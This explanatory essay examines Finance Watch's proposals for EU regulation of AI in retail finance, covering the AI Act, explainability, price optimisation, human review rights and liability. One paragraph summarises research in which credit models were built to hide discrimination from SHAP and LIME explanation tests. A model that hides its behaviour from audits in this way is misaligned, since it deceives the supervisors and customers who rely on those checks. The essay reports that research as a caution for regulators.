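# Finance Watch's Proposals for Regulating AI in Finance

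## Finance Watch and the EU rules on AI in finance

Finance Watch is a non-profit association in Brussels that researches financial regulation and lobbies for what it considers the public interest. It was created in response to the financial crisis of 2008. In June 2010, 22 members of the European Parliament, from all the main political groups, called for a counterweight to the financial industry's lobbyists. Another 140 elected politicians signed the call, and the association held its founding assembly on 30 June 2011.

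Finance Watch's members are individuals and civil society organisations such as consumer groups, trade unions and housing associations. Each member has one vote and must show independence from the financial industry before joining. Norwood (2026), in *Financial inclusion and consumer rights in an AI world*, counts 110 member organisations, 20 European countries and 17 staff.

Finance Watch is funded partly by the EU and partly by foundations, donors and membership fees. The Commission started giving it grants in 2012 because consumer bodies could not afford to follow highly technical files and some of them thought the Commission heard too much from industry. A separate law has covered the funding since 2017, which the European Parliament (2017) summarises as a programme to support two non-profits, Finance Watch and Better Finance, until the end of 2020. Agence Europe's *European Commission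 gives positive assessment of work of Finance Watch* puts the sum at €6 million for the two groups and reports the Commission's view that the spending had generally met its objectives. However, the Commission was assessing its own programme, and Finance Watch lobbies the Commission while relying partly on EU grants.

Thierry Philipponnat and Peter Norwood have put their names to Finance Watch's work on AI. Philipponnat, the chief economist, spent twenty years as a banker and markets professional before founding Finance Watch, which he led until 2014. He returned in 2019 and has also sat on the board of the French markets regulator. Norwood, a senior research and advocacy officer, presents the proposals on retail finance, meaning the loans, insurance, payments and investment advice that firms sell to individuals.

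### The documents

Philipponnat's report "Artificial intelligence in finance: how to trust a black box?" appeared in March 2025. *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2025), a post on a consumer law blog, lists its three demands: extend the EU's AI Act to all financial services, make providers of AI-powered services liable for the damage their systems cause, and check existing financial law for gaps. "Protecting EU consumers in the age of AI-driven retail finance" followed on 16 July 2025. According to MLex's *Don’t delay EU AI rules, address risks unique to retail finance* (2025), it asked the EU to treat AI in all retail financial services as high-risk, add rules specific to finance and harmonise liability. Norwood's slides of 17 March 2026 repeat these proposals in more detail and criticise the Commission for proposing to loosen the rules. In 2026 Finance Watch also answered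 a consultation by the Financial Stability Board, an international body of finance ministries, central banks and regulators, arguing in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that voluntary good practice will not be enough.

The proposals do not call for a ban on AI in finance. Norwood grants that AI can speed up contracts, answer customers' questions at any hour and cut firms' costs, and that firms might pass the savings on. He weighs these benefits against the risks of mis-selling, unfair price differences, wrongly refused claims, customers who cannot get redress, and biased models that shut people out of credit or insurance.

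### How much European finance uses AI

Norwood's slides open with the share of insurers that use AI, which is half in non-life insurance (car, home and the like) and 24% in life insurance. The figures come from the *Report on the Digitalisation of the European Insurance Sector* (2024) by EIOPA, the EU authority for insurance and pensions, and cover only the firms that answered its survey. A further 30% in non-life and 39% in life expected to start using AI within three years. EIOPA (2024) dates the survey to 2023, so the figures were about three years old when Norwood showed them and are probably too low by now.

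Newer surveys are hard to compare with the older one because they mostly ask about generative AI, the kind that writes text or code. EIOPA (2025) opened such a survey in May 2025, and 347 insurers in 25 countries responded. EIOPA (2026) found that nearly two-thirds of them already used generative AI, mostly in trials. The law firm DLA Piper puts the share at 65%, and reports that 23% planned to use it within three years and that 64% of the uses were internal to the insurer. Tools that support human decisions were common, and more autonomous ones were becoming more common. Insurers named the difficulty of explaining outputs among the main risks.

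Banks are further along, with nearly nine in ten significant euro area banks using generative AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026), which covers a speech by European Central Bank (ECB) president Christine Lagarde on 30 September 2026. But firms give AI little authority. Lagarde cited a 2026 survey in which 5% of asset managers gave AI autonomous or semi-autonomous power over trades or recommendations.

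These surveys count a bank as an AI user whether its staff summarise documents with a chatbot or it uses AI to refuse mortgages. Only the second use raises the concerns on Norwood's list, and none of the surveys shows how common it is, so the numbers are of limited use for Finance Watch's case.

### The two financial uses in the AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on AI systems. A firm's duties under the Act grow with the risk of the use. A few uses are illegal, a longer list counts as high-risk and carries heavy duties, some require only that people know they are dealing with a machine, and most carry almost no duties.

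Two entries on the high-risk list are specific to finance:

- evaluating the creditworthiness of individuals or setting their credit score, except to detect fraud;
- assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance.

The lawmakers explained in the Act's preamble that they were concerned because a credit score can decide whether someone gets housing, electricity or a phone contract, and a bad decision on life or health insurance can damage a person's livelihood or lead to exclusion and discrimination. The list does not include loans to companies.

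Most of the duties fall on the provider, the firm that develops the system and puts it into service under its own name. A bank that builds its own scoring model is both provider and user. Norwood picks out four articles.

Article 9, on risk management, requires the provider to identify the known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate how serious they are, take measures against them and test the system. The provider must keep doing this for as long as the system is in use. For a credit model, an obvious risk is that it turns down applicants from one ethnic group more often than the group's repayment record would justify.

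Article 10 requires the data used to train, validate and test the model to be relevant and sufficiently representative, and the provider must examine them for bias and correct what it finds. Norwood summarises this as "high quality and unbiased data", which is a little stronger than the law, because the Act requires data to be free of errors only "to the best extent possible".

Article 12 requires the system to log events automatically throughout its life so that people can later trace what it did. Article 14 requires it to be designed so that a person can oversee it. That person must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, avoid trusting it too readily, and override or stop it. Finance Watch's black box argument is mainly about whether anyone can do this when a model's output comes without reasons.

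Lenders and insurers that only use a high-risk system, rather than provide it, must assign competent people to oversee it and assess its effect on fundamental rights before first use. *Credit scoring and AI*, by Martin and Müller, includes this assessment in its consumer-side overview of the Act. A provider can avoid the high-risk category if its system does only a narrow preparatory task, but not if the system profiles people, which scoring an individual borrower normally involves. The AI Omnibus, an amendment adopted in June 2026, has postponed the high-risk duties.

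Many of the AI uses that retail customers encounter are not on the list. The table shows how the Act treats each use Norwood names, alongside the main other EU law that covers it.

| Use of AI | High-risk under the AI Act? | Main other EU law, besides data protection |
|---|---|---|
| Creditworthiness of individuals | Yes | Consumer Credit Directive, Mortgage Credit Directive |
| Risk and pricing, life and health insurance | Yes | Insurance Distribution Directive, Solvency II |
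| Risk and pricing, car and home insurance | No | Insurance Distribution Directive, Solvency II |
| Handling of insurance claims | No | Solvency II, alongside national contract law |
| Robo-advice and automated portfolio management | No | MiFID II (investment services) |
| Identity checks on new customers | No, if they only confirm a claimed identity | Anti-money-laundering rules |
| Chatbots | No, but customers must know it is a machine | Rules on distance selling of financial services |

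Norwood writes that the Act "applies only to two financial-sector applications". Strictly, only the high-risk duties are limited to those two; the bans and the chatbot rule apply to finance as they do to any other sector. The complaint is still reasonable, because the distinction between the uses listed as high-risk and those left out is hard to defend in some cases. EU law makes liability insurance compulsory for motor vehicles, so if a pricing model sets a premium that a driver can't afford, the driver may lose the use of the car and perhaps a job as a result. That looks much like the harm to livelihoods that put life and health insurance on the list.

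### Data protection, sectoral laws and the supervisors

Unlisted uses that involve personal data must still comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies whether or not a firm uses AI. A firm may collect personal data only for a stated purpose, may use no more than that purpose requires, and must keep the data accurate. Article 22 also gives people the right not to be subject to a decision made solely by machine if it has legal or similarly serious effects, with exceptions for contracts, consent and specific laws. In a 2023 ruling on the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision when the lender relies on it heavily.

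Norwood correctly objects that the GDPR does not specify which data are relevant to which financial use. The omission matters because "no more than necessary" is a weak limit if an insurer can argue that almost any fact about a customer helps to predict claims.

The EU's sectoral laws, which each cover one part of finance, could be more specific, but so far most are not. By Norwood's count, lawmakers drafted only two of them with AI explicitly in mind: the revised Consumer Credit Directive and the rules on distance selling of financial services, both from 2023. Under the credit directive, lenders may not judge creditworthiness on sensitive data, such as health data, or on data from social networks. Applicants assessed by automated means can ask for a human to step in, explain the assessment and review the decision. The distance-selling rules let customers dealing with a chatbot or robo-adviser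 ask for a person before signing.

Norwood's slides also state that existing sectoral laws date from before AI systems "even existed or were widely used". The claim that the laws predate AI systems is wrong, because lenders had automated scoring decades before MiFID II, which dates from 2014 and has its own rules for algorithmic trading. Older laws also bind firms whatever tool they use, so an investment firm must recommend suitable products whether a person or a program picks them. But these laws generally don't specify which data firms may use to train a model, or give customers a right to a human reviewer.

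Supervision is mostly national. Each member state has authorities that license and inspect banks, insurers and investment firms, although the ECB directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area. Three European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs) work at EU level: the EBA for banking, EIOPA for insurance and pensions, and ESMA for securities markets. They draft technical standards, which become law once the Commission adopts them, and issue guidelines that national authorities must follow or explain why they do not. The ESAs do not inspect firms themselves, with a few exceptions such as ESMA's supervision of credit rating agencies.

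The AI Act builds on this structure. By default, the national financial supervisor also enforces the high-risk rules when a regulated firm uses a listed system in its financial services, though a member state may choose another authority if it ensures coordination. Data protection authorities enforce the GDPR separately. Two or three authorities can therefore oversee a bank's credit model. The insurance supervisor and the data protection authority oversee a home insurer's pricing model, but neither has high-risk duties to enforce for that model.

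### Whether a regression counts as AI

The duties in the AI Act apply only to software that counts as an "AI system", and it is unclear whether credit-scoring software does. The definition covers machine-based systems that work with some autonomy and infer from their inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. The preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people.

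A traditional scorecard sits awkwardly between the two. Many use logistic regression, a statistical method much older than the current wave of AI. The lender takes its past loans and estimates how far each fact about a borrower raised or lowered the odds of default. With invented weights, the result might be

z = −3 + 2d + 0.8m, and p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

where d is the applicant's debt divided by yearly income, m is the number of payments missed last year and p is the estimated chance of default. An applicant with d = 0.5 and one missed payment gets z = −1.2 and a risk of about 23%. Without the missed payment the risk is 12%. The computer found the weights in the data, which sounds like inference. Once it has them, the model is a formula that a clerk could work through with a calculator.

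In February 2025 the Commission published guidelines on the definition of an AI system. They exclude systems for improving mathematical optimisation, or for speeding up well-established optimisation methods, and name linear and logistic regression as examples. The Commission reasoned that such systems can infer but do not go beyond basic data processing. Lenders could read this as an exemption for the classic scorecard, although the passage is about optimisation and the guidelines elsewhere treat learning from labelled examples, which is how a lender fits a scorecard, as a typical AI technique. The guidelines don't bind the courts, and the Court of Justice ultimately decides what the definition means.

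If the generous reading holds, a lender that uses a neural network would have to meet Articles 9 to 14, but a lender that uses a scorecard to make the same decision about the same applicant would not. Both would still have to comply with the GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive.

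## Limits on models that cannot be explained

Finance Watch argues that a firm can't answer for a decision it can't explain. Finance Watch put the argument to the Financial Stability Board in roughly these steps:

1. AI draws conclusions from correlations in its training data. People do this too, but they can also deduce, look for the likeliest explanation, or go by rules of thumb and intuition.
2. Financial regulation, and the methods that financial firms use, rest on causation. Someone must be able to connect a cause to its consequence "in every individual case", whereas a correlation holds only across a group.
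3. Accountability, responsibility and transparency all depend on being able to make that connection.
4. AI systems are black boxes, whose outputs come without clear reasons. People can't analyse such outputs, so it is "impractical, if not impossible" for them to intervene.
5. Customers, investors and regulators may therefore miss errors, biases and risks to the financial system.

Philipponnat was blunter about the fourth step in the March 2025 report. According to the summary in *Artificial intelligence in financial services*, Philipponnat considered human oversight of a black box impossible.

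The argument combines two separate complaints, that AI relies on correlations and that nobody can see how it reached its output. A traditional credit scorecard, for example, relies entirely on correlations, yet a clerk can follow every step.

### Correlations in insurance and credit

Insurers priced on correlations long before they had computers. Young drivers pay more because as a group they have more accidents, though no insurer can tell which of them will crash. Insurance Europe, the European insurers' federation, describes statistical modelling as core to the business "for centuries" in its *Response to EC targeted consultation on AI in the financial sector* (2024). Insurance could hardly exist without such correlations, so Finance Watch is wrong that the financial system as a whole works from causes in individual cases.

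Lending is similar. In the invented scorecard above, one missed payment nearly doubled the estimated risk of default. The lender doesn't know whether missed payments cause defaults or whether both result from something else, such as losing a job. But it can tell the applicant what raised the estimate, and if it recorded the payment wrongly, the applicant can object, which is enough to correct the mistake and hold the lender responsible. The applicant needs the reason for the decision, which is much easier to give than the cause of a possible default.

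The point about causes is stronger where the law depends on why a correlation exists. Since a 2011 ruling by the Court of Justice, EU insurers may not charge men and women different premiums. They must also avoid unjustified proxies, meaning permitted facts that stand in for forbidden ones. EIOPA's *Opinion on AI governance and risk management* (2025) repeats two examples that the Commission gave for car insurance. An insurer may charge more for a bigger engine, even though men tend to drive more powerful cars, but it may not base the price on the driver's size or weight. All three correlate with sex, but engine size has its own plausible connection with accidents. To judge whether a proxy is justified, an insurer has to know which facts its model uses and have some idea why they matter, and an opaque model makes both hard.

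Rules against market abuse face the same difficulty. They rely on concepts such as intent and causation, and legal scholars on the Oxford Law Blogs argue that these concepts can fail when an autonomous black-box system does the trading. Their argument supports Finance Watch's position, although it concerns capital markets rather than the retail customers Norwood writes about.

### Readable models and explanation methods

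Finance Watch also claims that AI outputs are closed to human analysis "by definition". That is too sweeping, because some machine-learning models are easy to read. A generalised additive model, for instance, learns a separate curve for each fact about a borrower and adds up the results:

score = f₁(debt) + f₂(missed payments) + f₃(income) + …

The computer fits the curves to the data, so they can capture patterns that a scorecard's fixed weights can't. The lender can plot each curve, see if the risk falls where it should rise, and correct the curve. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that firms should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes afterwards. Her team at Duke University had entered such a model in a 2018 contest run by the credit-scoring company FICO, and it was about as accurate as the black boxes.

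EIOPA accepts that more accurate models are often harder to explain, and that there may be no explainable alternative for images, video and text. For tabular data about a borrower, using an explainable model seems to sacrifice little accuracy, so a lender that chooses an opaque one should have a good reason.

Firms that use opaque models anyway can apply methods that explain an output after the fact. CFA Institute (2025), the global association of investment professionals, urged the financial sector to make explainability a priority and recommended such techniques. One of the best known is SHAP, which InvestmentNews' *Explaining the unexplainable* (2025) covers in an account of AI loan decisions. An invented example shows how it works. Suppose an opaque model gives these risks of default:

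| | No missed payments | One missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Low debt | 10% | 16% |
| High debt | 14% | 30% |

An applicant with high debt and one missed payment has a risk of 30%. SHAP compares this with a reference case, an applicant with low debt and no missed payments whose risk is 10%, and divides the 20-point difference between the two facts. Adding the missed payment first raises the risk by 6 points, while adding it after the debt raises the risk by 16. SHAP attributes the average, 11 points, to the missed payment. The same method attributes 9 points to the debt.

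The table shows that a clean payment record would have cut the risk by 16 points, but the applicant might conclude that it would have cut it by only 11. The explanation also depends on the reference case. If the lender compares the same applicant with someone who has high debt and no missed payments, the missed payment accounts for all 16 points of the difference and the debt for none. Both calculations are correct, and the lender picks which one the customer sees. A counterfactual explanation ("with no missed payments, your risk would have been 14%") is more useful to someone who wants to know what to change, though it leaves out other changes that would have helped.

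A dishonest firm can also design a model so that explanations of it are misleading. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues built models, including one for credit, that discriminated against real people but not in the artificial cases that SHAP and a similar method, LIME, generate to test a model. The resulting explanations often hid the discrimination.

In its response to the Financial Stability Board, Finance Watch doesn't discuss readable models or explanation methods. But its point about causes applies to SHAP, which measures how much the model relied on a fact, not why that fact is associated with default. This doesn't answer Rudin's argument, because a lender with a readable model can give its true reasons without a method like SHAP.

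Finance Watch and EIOPA disagree most clearly about systems that nobody can explain. EIOPA would let insurers compensate with other safeguards, such as better control of the data or human oversight. Finance Watch thinks people cannot effectively oversee a system they cannot explain. Who is right depends on whether a person can check the output independently. Insurance Europe describes software that estimates repair costs from a customer's photos of a damaged car. An assessor who doubts the estimate can inspect the car, but a loan officer who doubts a 30% risk of default has nothing comparable to inspect and may not find out for years whether the figure was right.

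### Wider high-risk duties

Finance Watch asked the Financial Stability Board for "robust explainability requirements" and for binding standards that governments would then write into law. It has not proposed an outright ban on opaque models, either to the Board or in Norwood's slides. If AI outputs were by definition beyond human analysis, no system could meet an explainability requirement and it would amount to a ban, so the proposal is milder than the argument behind it. Finance Watch didn't tell the Board what would count as an adequate explanation. This is a serious gap, because a lender could satisfy a loose requirement with a SHAP list like the one above.

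Finance Watch's main proposal is to put more uses of AI in the AI Act's high-risk category, but it has described the scope in different ways. According to MLex's summary, the July 2025 report covered only retail services, while Norwood's slides and the March 2025 report refer to "all financial services". Taken literally, the broader wording would add loans to companies and trading between banks. The retail version fits the Act better, because the high-risk duties exist to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Norwood's slides are about consumers, so he may mean only retail services.

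Even the retail version would require a chatbot that tells customers when their branch opens to have a risk management system, logs and human oversight, unless it qualified for the exemption for narrow tasks. Article 7 of the Act offers a more selective route, letting the Commission add a use to the high-risk list if it falls within an area the list already covers and is at least as risky as the uses already there. There is a decent case for adding car insurance pricing and claims handling. Insurance Europe points out that some member states treat private motor liability insurance as part of social security, though it opposes classing such insurance as high-risk.

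The extension would also miss any model that doesn't count as AI. Insurers have long used generalised linear models, a family that includes logistic regression. Insurance Europe argues that these fall outside the Act because they neither operate with autonomy nor adapt after deployment. The point about adaptation is weak, since under the Act's definition an AI system "may" adapt but doesn't have to. The Actuarial Association of Europe (AAE), in *EIOPA Consultation* (2025), asked for a clearer boundary between AI and traditional actuarial models. The boundary matters less under insurance law because, as EIOPA notes, that law requires proportionate controls on mathematical models whether or not they are AI.

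### Rules on data

Norwood also wants sectoral laws, such as those on insurance distribution and investment services, to specify which data firms may collect and use in AI systems, including data for training, testing and validating models. *Big data and AI in insurances* (2020), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, had asked for clear limits on insurers' data. The Consumer Credit Directive's exclusion of social network data offers an example to copy.

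Such rules might target some of the pricing practices in Britain. Insurers there use up to 400 data points to price home and car policies, including the customer's email domain and the time of day they apply, according to Fairer Finance's *Insurance industry’s data driven pricing model faces public backlash*. The consumer group found no obvious link between most of these data points and risk, and 72% of consumers thought it unfair to charge different rates based on an email address. An insurer could reply that the email domain predicts claims. Lawmakers could use Finance Watch's argument about causes to require a plausible reason for the connection as well as the connection itself.

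Lawmakers could list the data that firms may not use or the data that they may use. Firms can get round a list of forbidden data fairly easily, since a model can often infer the forbidden data from other data. A list of permitted data is stricter but could block products that customers like. Insurance Europe's *Position paper on the European Commission's (EC) public consultation* (2025), for example, defends insurance policies that track how people drive, which can save money for young drivers who would otherwise pay high premiums.

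Limits on testing data could even make discrimination harder to detect, because a firm may need data on ethnicity to check whether its model treats ethnic groups differently. Insurance Europe complained in 2024 that the AI Act allowed the use of sensitive data to detect and correct bias only for high-risk systems. A data rule for finance would need a similar exception, or firms would have a legal excuse not to test for bias.

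### Two drivers with the same risk

Price optimisation is a good test of the proposals. It means setting a customer's price based partly on how much that customer is likely to tolerate. In an invented example, two drivers each cost an insurer €400 a year in expected claims and €40 in service, but the first compares prices every year and the second rarely does. The insurer's model estimates how likely each driver is to renew at two prices. The expected profit at each price is the chance of renewal multiplied by the difference between the price and the €440 cost.

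| | Renews at €480 | Expected profit | Renews at €560 | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First driver | 80% | €32 | 10% | €12 |
| Second driver | 95% | €38 | 90% | €108 |

The insurer charges the first driver €480. It charges the second €560 because she is unlikely to leave, and it could easily explain this in a letter. Requiring explainability would expose the practice and might embarrass the insurer, but wouldn't forbid it.

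EU law already restricts the practice. EIOPA's *Supervisory statement on differential pricing practices in non-life insurance lines of business* (2023) condemns "price walking", in which an insurer repeatedly raises a customer's premium at renewal for reasons unrelated to risk or cost. Raising premiums this way because the customer rarely shops around breaches the Insurance Distribution Directive's duty to treat customers honestly and fairly, whether or not the insurer uses AI. EIOPA suggests that firms monitor the ratio of the actual premium to the premium that risk and cost would justify. Here the ratios are 1.09 and 1.27. Insurers may still offer discounts to attract and retain customers (EIOPA 2023). The insurer has therefore broken the law if it raised the second driver's premium to €560 over several renewals, but it may not have if €560 is the standard price and the first driver gets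 €80 off for threatening to leave.

| Rule | What the insurer must do | What happens to the €80 gap |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance law as EIOPA reads it | Stop repeated increases based on loyalty | Goes if it grew over several renewals, may survive as a discount |
| High-risk duties for car pricing | Manage risks, check data for bias, keep logs, allow oversight | Can survive, unless the checks find unlawful discrimination |
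| Data rules that exclude switching behaviour | Remove those data from pricing and training | Shrinks or goes, unless other data reveal who rarely switches |
| Ban on price optimisation | Ignore what each customer will tolerate | Goes |

Only the ban deals with the €80 directly. Norwood would put it in the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which covers consumer sales in every sector and lists practices that are always unfair. That would extend the prohibition beyond non-life insurance, which EIOPA's statement covers, to other products such as loans. Lenders have a motive to try the practice. University of Bath's *AI has the power to revolutionise lending* describes an algorithm that calculated the most profitable prices for a lender whose loans are sold by car dealerships. Salespeople already charged the riskiest customers about 0.5 percentage points more than the safest, and the most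 profitable difference was 1.07 points. Under the algorithm's prices, loans for everyone else were slightly cheaper.

A ban would make the two drivers' premiums equal, but it would not determine what that premium is. If the insurer has equal numbers of each kind of driver and must choose one of the two prices, it makes €120 for each pair of drivers by charging everyone €560, against €70 by charging everyone €480. At €560, the first driver loses the cheap deal or goes elsewhere. With four frequent switchers for every loyal customer, the insurer makes more at €480, and the loyal customer saves €80. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether a discount for new customers counts as price optimisation, since a discount for people who switch and a surcharge for people who don't can produce identical bills.

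### The industry's case

Insurers and banks reply that existing rules are enough. Insurance Europe wants new rules only where "real regulatory deficits exist" and defends pricing by risk. If careful drivers have to subsidise reckless ones, some will leave, and the price will rise for those who stay. This is a good argument against data rules that would stop insurers measuring risk, but it doesn't justify the second driver's extra €80, and Insurance Europe doesn't claim that it does.

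In EIOPA's *Resolution of comments table* (2023), the French insurer Macif objects to limits on pricing, arguing that competition should set prices and that the Insurance Distribution Directive doesn't specifically regulate them. If a court agreed, EIOPA's position on price walking would be hard to defend, so Macif's objection is also a reason to write an explicit ban into law. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, Ireland's 2022 regulations already deal explicitly with price walking in home and motor insurance.

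For the high-risk category, the industry's best evidence is EIOPA's 2025 Opinion, which explains what current insurance law requires for AI that the AI Act does not class as high-risk. Insurers must assess each system's impact, considering whether the insurance is compulsory, and apply suitable controls on data, records, explainability and oversight. These duties are close to those for high-risk systems, and they apply to car insurance. But the Opinion is guidance to national supervisors, and much of it leaves insurers to judge what is proportionate. Insurance Europe answered only "No" when the Commission asked in 2024 whether guidance of this kind would help.

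The industry also objects to the cost. AFME, a lobby group for banks in Europe's capital markets, warns in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) that missing technical standards could make compliance more expensive, and asks for the high-risk duties to be postponed until December 2027. Banks welcomed the delay when it came, according to Clancy's *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (2026). A contributor to Eurofi's *Scaling AI in the EU financial sector* (2026) adds that overlapping reporting burdens small and mid-sized firms most, and opposes another layer of AI law for finance "for now". These are better reasons for finishing the standards first than for keeping car insurance off the list permanently. AFME doesn't estimate the cost, and Norwood's slides contain no estimate of the harm that wider duties would prevent, so neither side has shown whether the benefits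 exceed the costs.

EIOPA itself sees gaps in the Insurance Distribution Directive where chatbots and automated advice tools replace human advisers, according to the newsletter *EIOPA flags AI gaps in insurance distribution*. The directive requires anyone who distributes insurance to have adequate knowledge, skills and good repute, and software can't meet requirements written for people.

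## Accountability of firms and the capacity of supervisors

Suppose a bank refuses a €6,000 loan to the applicant in the earlier example, who has high debt and one missed payment. The bank's opaque model puts her risk of default at 30%, above the bank's limit of 20%. Finance Watch wants her to be able to get a human review of the refusal, and compensation if a faulty model cost her money. It also warns that supervisors are struggling to keep pace with the firms they oversee.

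### The right to a human review

The applicant may already have a right to a review under Article 18 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), the revised Consumer Credit Directive. The article covers any assessment that involves automated processing of personal data. The lender must give a clear explanation that includes the logic of the processing and its effect on the decision, and the applicant can give her own view and ask for a review. If the lender rejects her, it must tell her that it used automated processing and how she can contest the result. According to the preamble in the Council of the EU's text (2023), the explanation should also cover the main variables, and a review need not end in a loan.

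Lenders in France have had to respect this right only since 20 November 2026, according to the government's notice to borrowers, Public Service's *Consumer credit* (2025). The directive sets that date for the whole EU, but the Commission opened proceedings against 23 of the 27 member states for failing to notify it that they had fully written the directive into national law, as the Cypriot news agency CNA reported. Where the national law is missing, an applicant generally can't enforce the directive against a private bank. The directive also excludes mortgages and loans above €100,000.

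The GDPR has included a right to human intervention since 2018, but only for decisions based *solely* on automated processing. If a loan officer genuinely weighs the model's output before refusing a loan, that right doesn't apply. The right in the Consumer Credit Directive still applies, because the assessment involved automated processing. Norwood asks lawmakers to add a right "aligned with" the directive's to other sectoral laws, which would give customers of insurers and investment firms the same broad protection.

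### Scores from outside the bank

Many lenders buy their scores from a credit bureau, which makes it harder to know whom to ask for an explanation. In *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023), a case before the Court of Justice of the EU, a German woman who had been refused a loan asked the credit bureau SCHUFA for information about her score. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the GDPR's rules on automated decisions would not cover the bureau, and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated. The Court therefore treated the score itself as the decision if it plays a "determining role" in whether the bank lends.

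The GDPR prohibits such decisions unless an exception applies, and the Court left the German court to check whether national law contained a valid one. Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal scholars, points out that the Court relied on the German court's description of the facts, in which a poor score nearly always led to refusal. A bank that gives the score less weight could argue that the ruling doesn't apply.

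In February 2025 the Court ruled on what the explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract, relying on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says that handing over the algorithm isn't enough, and that the firm must describe the procedure it actually applied so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the firm claims that the information includes trade secrets, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or court, which decides how much she may see.

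An opaque model can pass part of this test. The bank can tell the loan applicant that her risk would have been 14% without the missed payment just by changing one input and running the model again, which doesn't require anyone to understand the model. But the result doesn't show whether the missed payment should have counted so much.

### What a reviewer can do

Finance Watch asks for a right to human intervention but considers such intervention almost impossible with a black-box system, so firms that use one could not honour the right if it were taken literally.

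The contradiction mostly disappears if the reviewer's job is to decide the case rather than inspect the model. A loan officer can first check the facts. If the bank recorded a payment as missed when the applicant had paid on time, the officer corrects the record, runs the model again and gets 14%, which is below the bank's limit. The officer can also check whether the model used data that the directive forbids.

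If the facts are correct, the officer can disregard the model's output and reassess the application. The directive bases the assessment on income, expenses and other financial circumstances, which a person can read from payslips and bank statements. Suppose the applicant earns €2,300 a month, spends €1,500 on living costs and pays €350 on existing debts. At 8% interest over three years, the new loan would cost her €188 a month and leave her with €262. After looking into why she missed the payment, an officer could reasonably approve that loan without knowing how the model calculated 30%.

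However, Article 18 doesn't say that the reviewer must decide without the model. A bank could have an employee look at the 30% again and confirm the refusal. The employee has good reason to confirm it, because they may be held responsible if they approve a loan against the model's recommendation and it defaults, while nobody finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Requiring the reviewer to decide afresh would be an obvious improvement, but Norwood's slides don't propose it. The requirement would probably have to come from the EU, since the law firm Loyens & Loeff explains that member states may add rules only on matters the directive doesn't regulate.

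The right would also work better for some services than others. A person can recheck a claim for a damaged car or reconsider whether a fund suits a customer. Insurance premiums are much harder to recalculate by hand, because a fair premium depends on the accidents of thousands of other drivers. A reviewer can check the driver's age, car and claims history, but can hardly work out a new premium from one file. The reviewer also couldn't tell from one file that a model overcharges an ethnic group.

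### Proving that the model caused a loss

A review may also come too late. Suppose the bank did record the payment wrongly, but by the time it admits the mistake the applicant has borrowed the €6,000 elsewhere at 18% instead of 8%. She will pay about €1,040 more in interest over three years.

To recover the money under ordinary fault rules, she has to prove that the bank was at fault, that the fault led to the model's output and that the output caused her loss. The bank holds most of the evidence. Even if she proves the mistake, the bank has a good defence. The Consumer Credit Directive leaves lenders free to refuse people who pass the assessment, so the bank can say that it would have turned her down anyway.

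The Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to make such claims easier. It covered claims outside contract, including, according to The Stack's *European policymakers have buried a controversial “AI liability directive*, claims over unlawful discrimination by algorithms. The proposal had two main tools:

- If a claimant had a plausible case about a high-risk system, a court could order the firm to disclose evidence. If the firm refused, the court would presume that it had breached its duty of care.
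- If the claimant showed a relevant fault, such as a failure to check training data, and the fault had probably influenced the output, the court would presume that it had. The firm could rebut the presumption.

For systems outside the high-risk category, there was no disclosure order, and the presumption applied only if the court considered the link excessively difficult to prove. Finance Watch's plan to class more financial AI as high-risk would therefore also help a driver who sues over a car insurance model, if a similar law were in force.

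The European Parliament's internal market committee called the proposal premature and unnecessary, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, while national governments held only preliminary talks. On 11 February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement", as Euronews (2025) reported, and it formally did so in October. A Commission official blamed the difficulty of the file, while supporters in Parliament blamed pressure from the tech industry, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*. The Commission gave up rather early, since Poland, which chaired the Council at the time, had been interested in continuing.

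### Reversing the burden of proof

Norwood asks for a regime "similar to the AI Liability Directive" that reverses the burden of proof in the claimant's favour. But under the directive, the claimant normally still had to prove fault, and the court then presumed only the causal link between that fault and the AI system's output.

| What has to be proved | Ordinary fault rules | Proposed AI Liability Directive | Reversed burden |
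|---|---|---|---|
| The bank was at fault | Applicant proves it | Applicant proves it, helped by disclosure | Bank disproves it, if the reversal covers fault |
| The fault led to the output | Applicant proves it | Court presumes it if reasonably likely | Bank disproves it |
| The output caused the loss | Applicant proves it | Applicant proves it | Unclear |
| The size of the loss | Applicant proves it | Applicant proves it | Probably still the applicant |

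Norwood's slides don't specify which of these the reversal would cover. The third row matters most to the refused applicant. If the reversal covered it, the bank would have to show that it would have refused her even with the correct record. Otherwise, she could get nothing even if she proved everything else.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive won't help her. According to Maastricht University's *The Withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive*, lawmakers adopted it in October 2024. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes claims easier to prove in complex cases. But it compensates only for death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data. Its preamble states that purely economic loss and discrimination don't by themselves give rise to liability.

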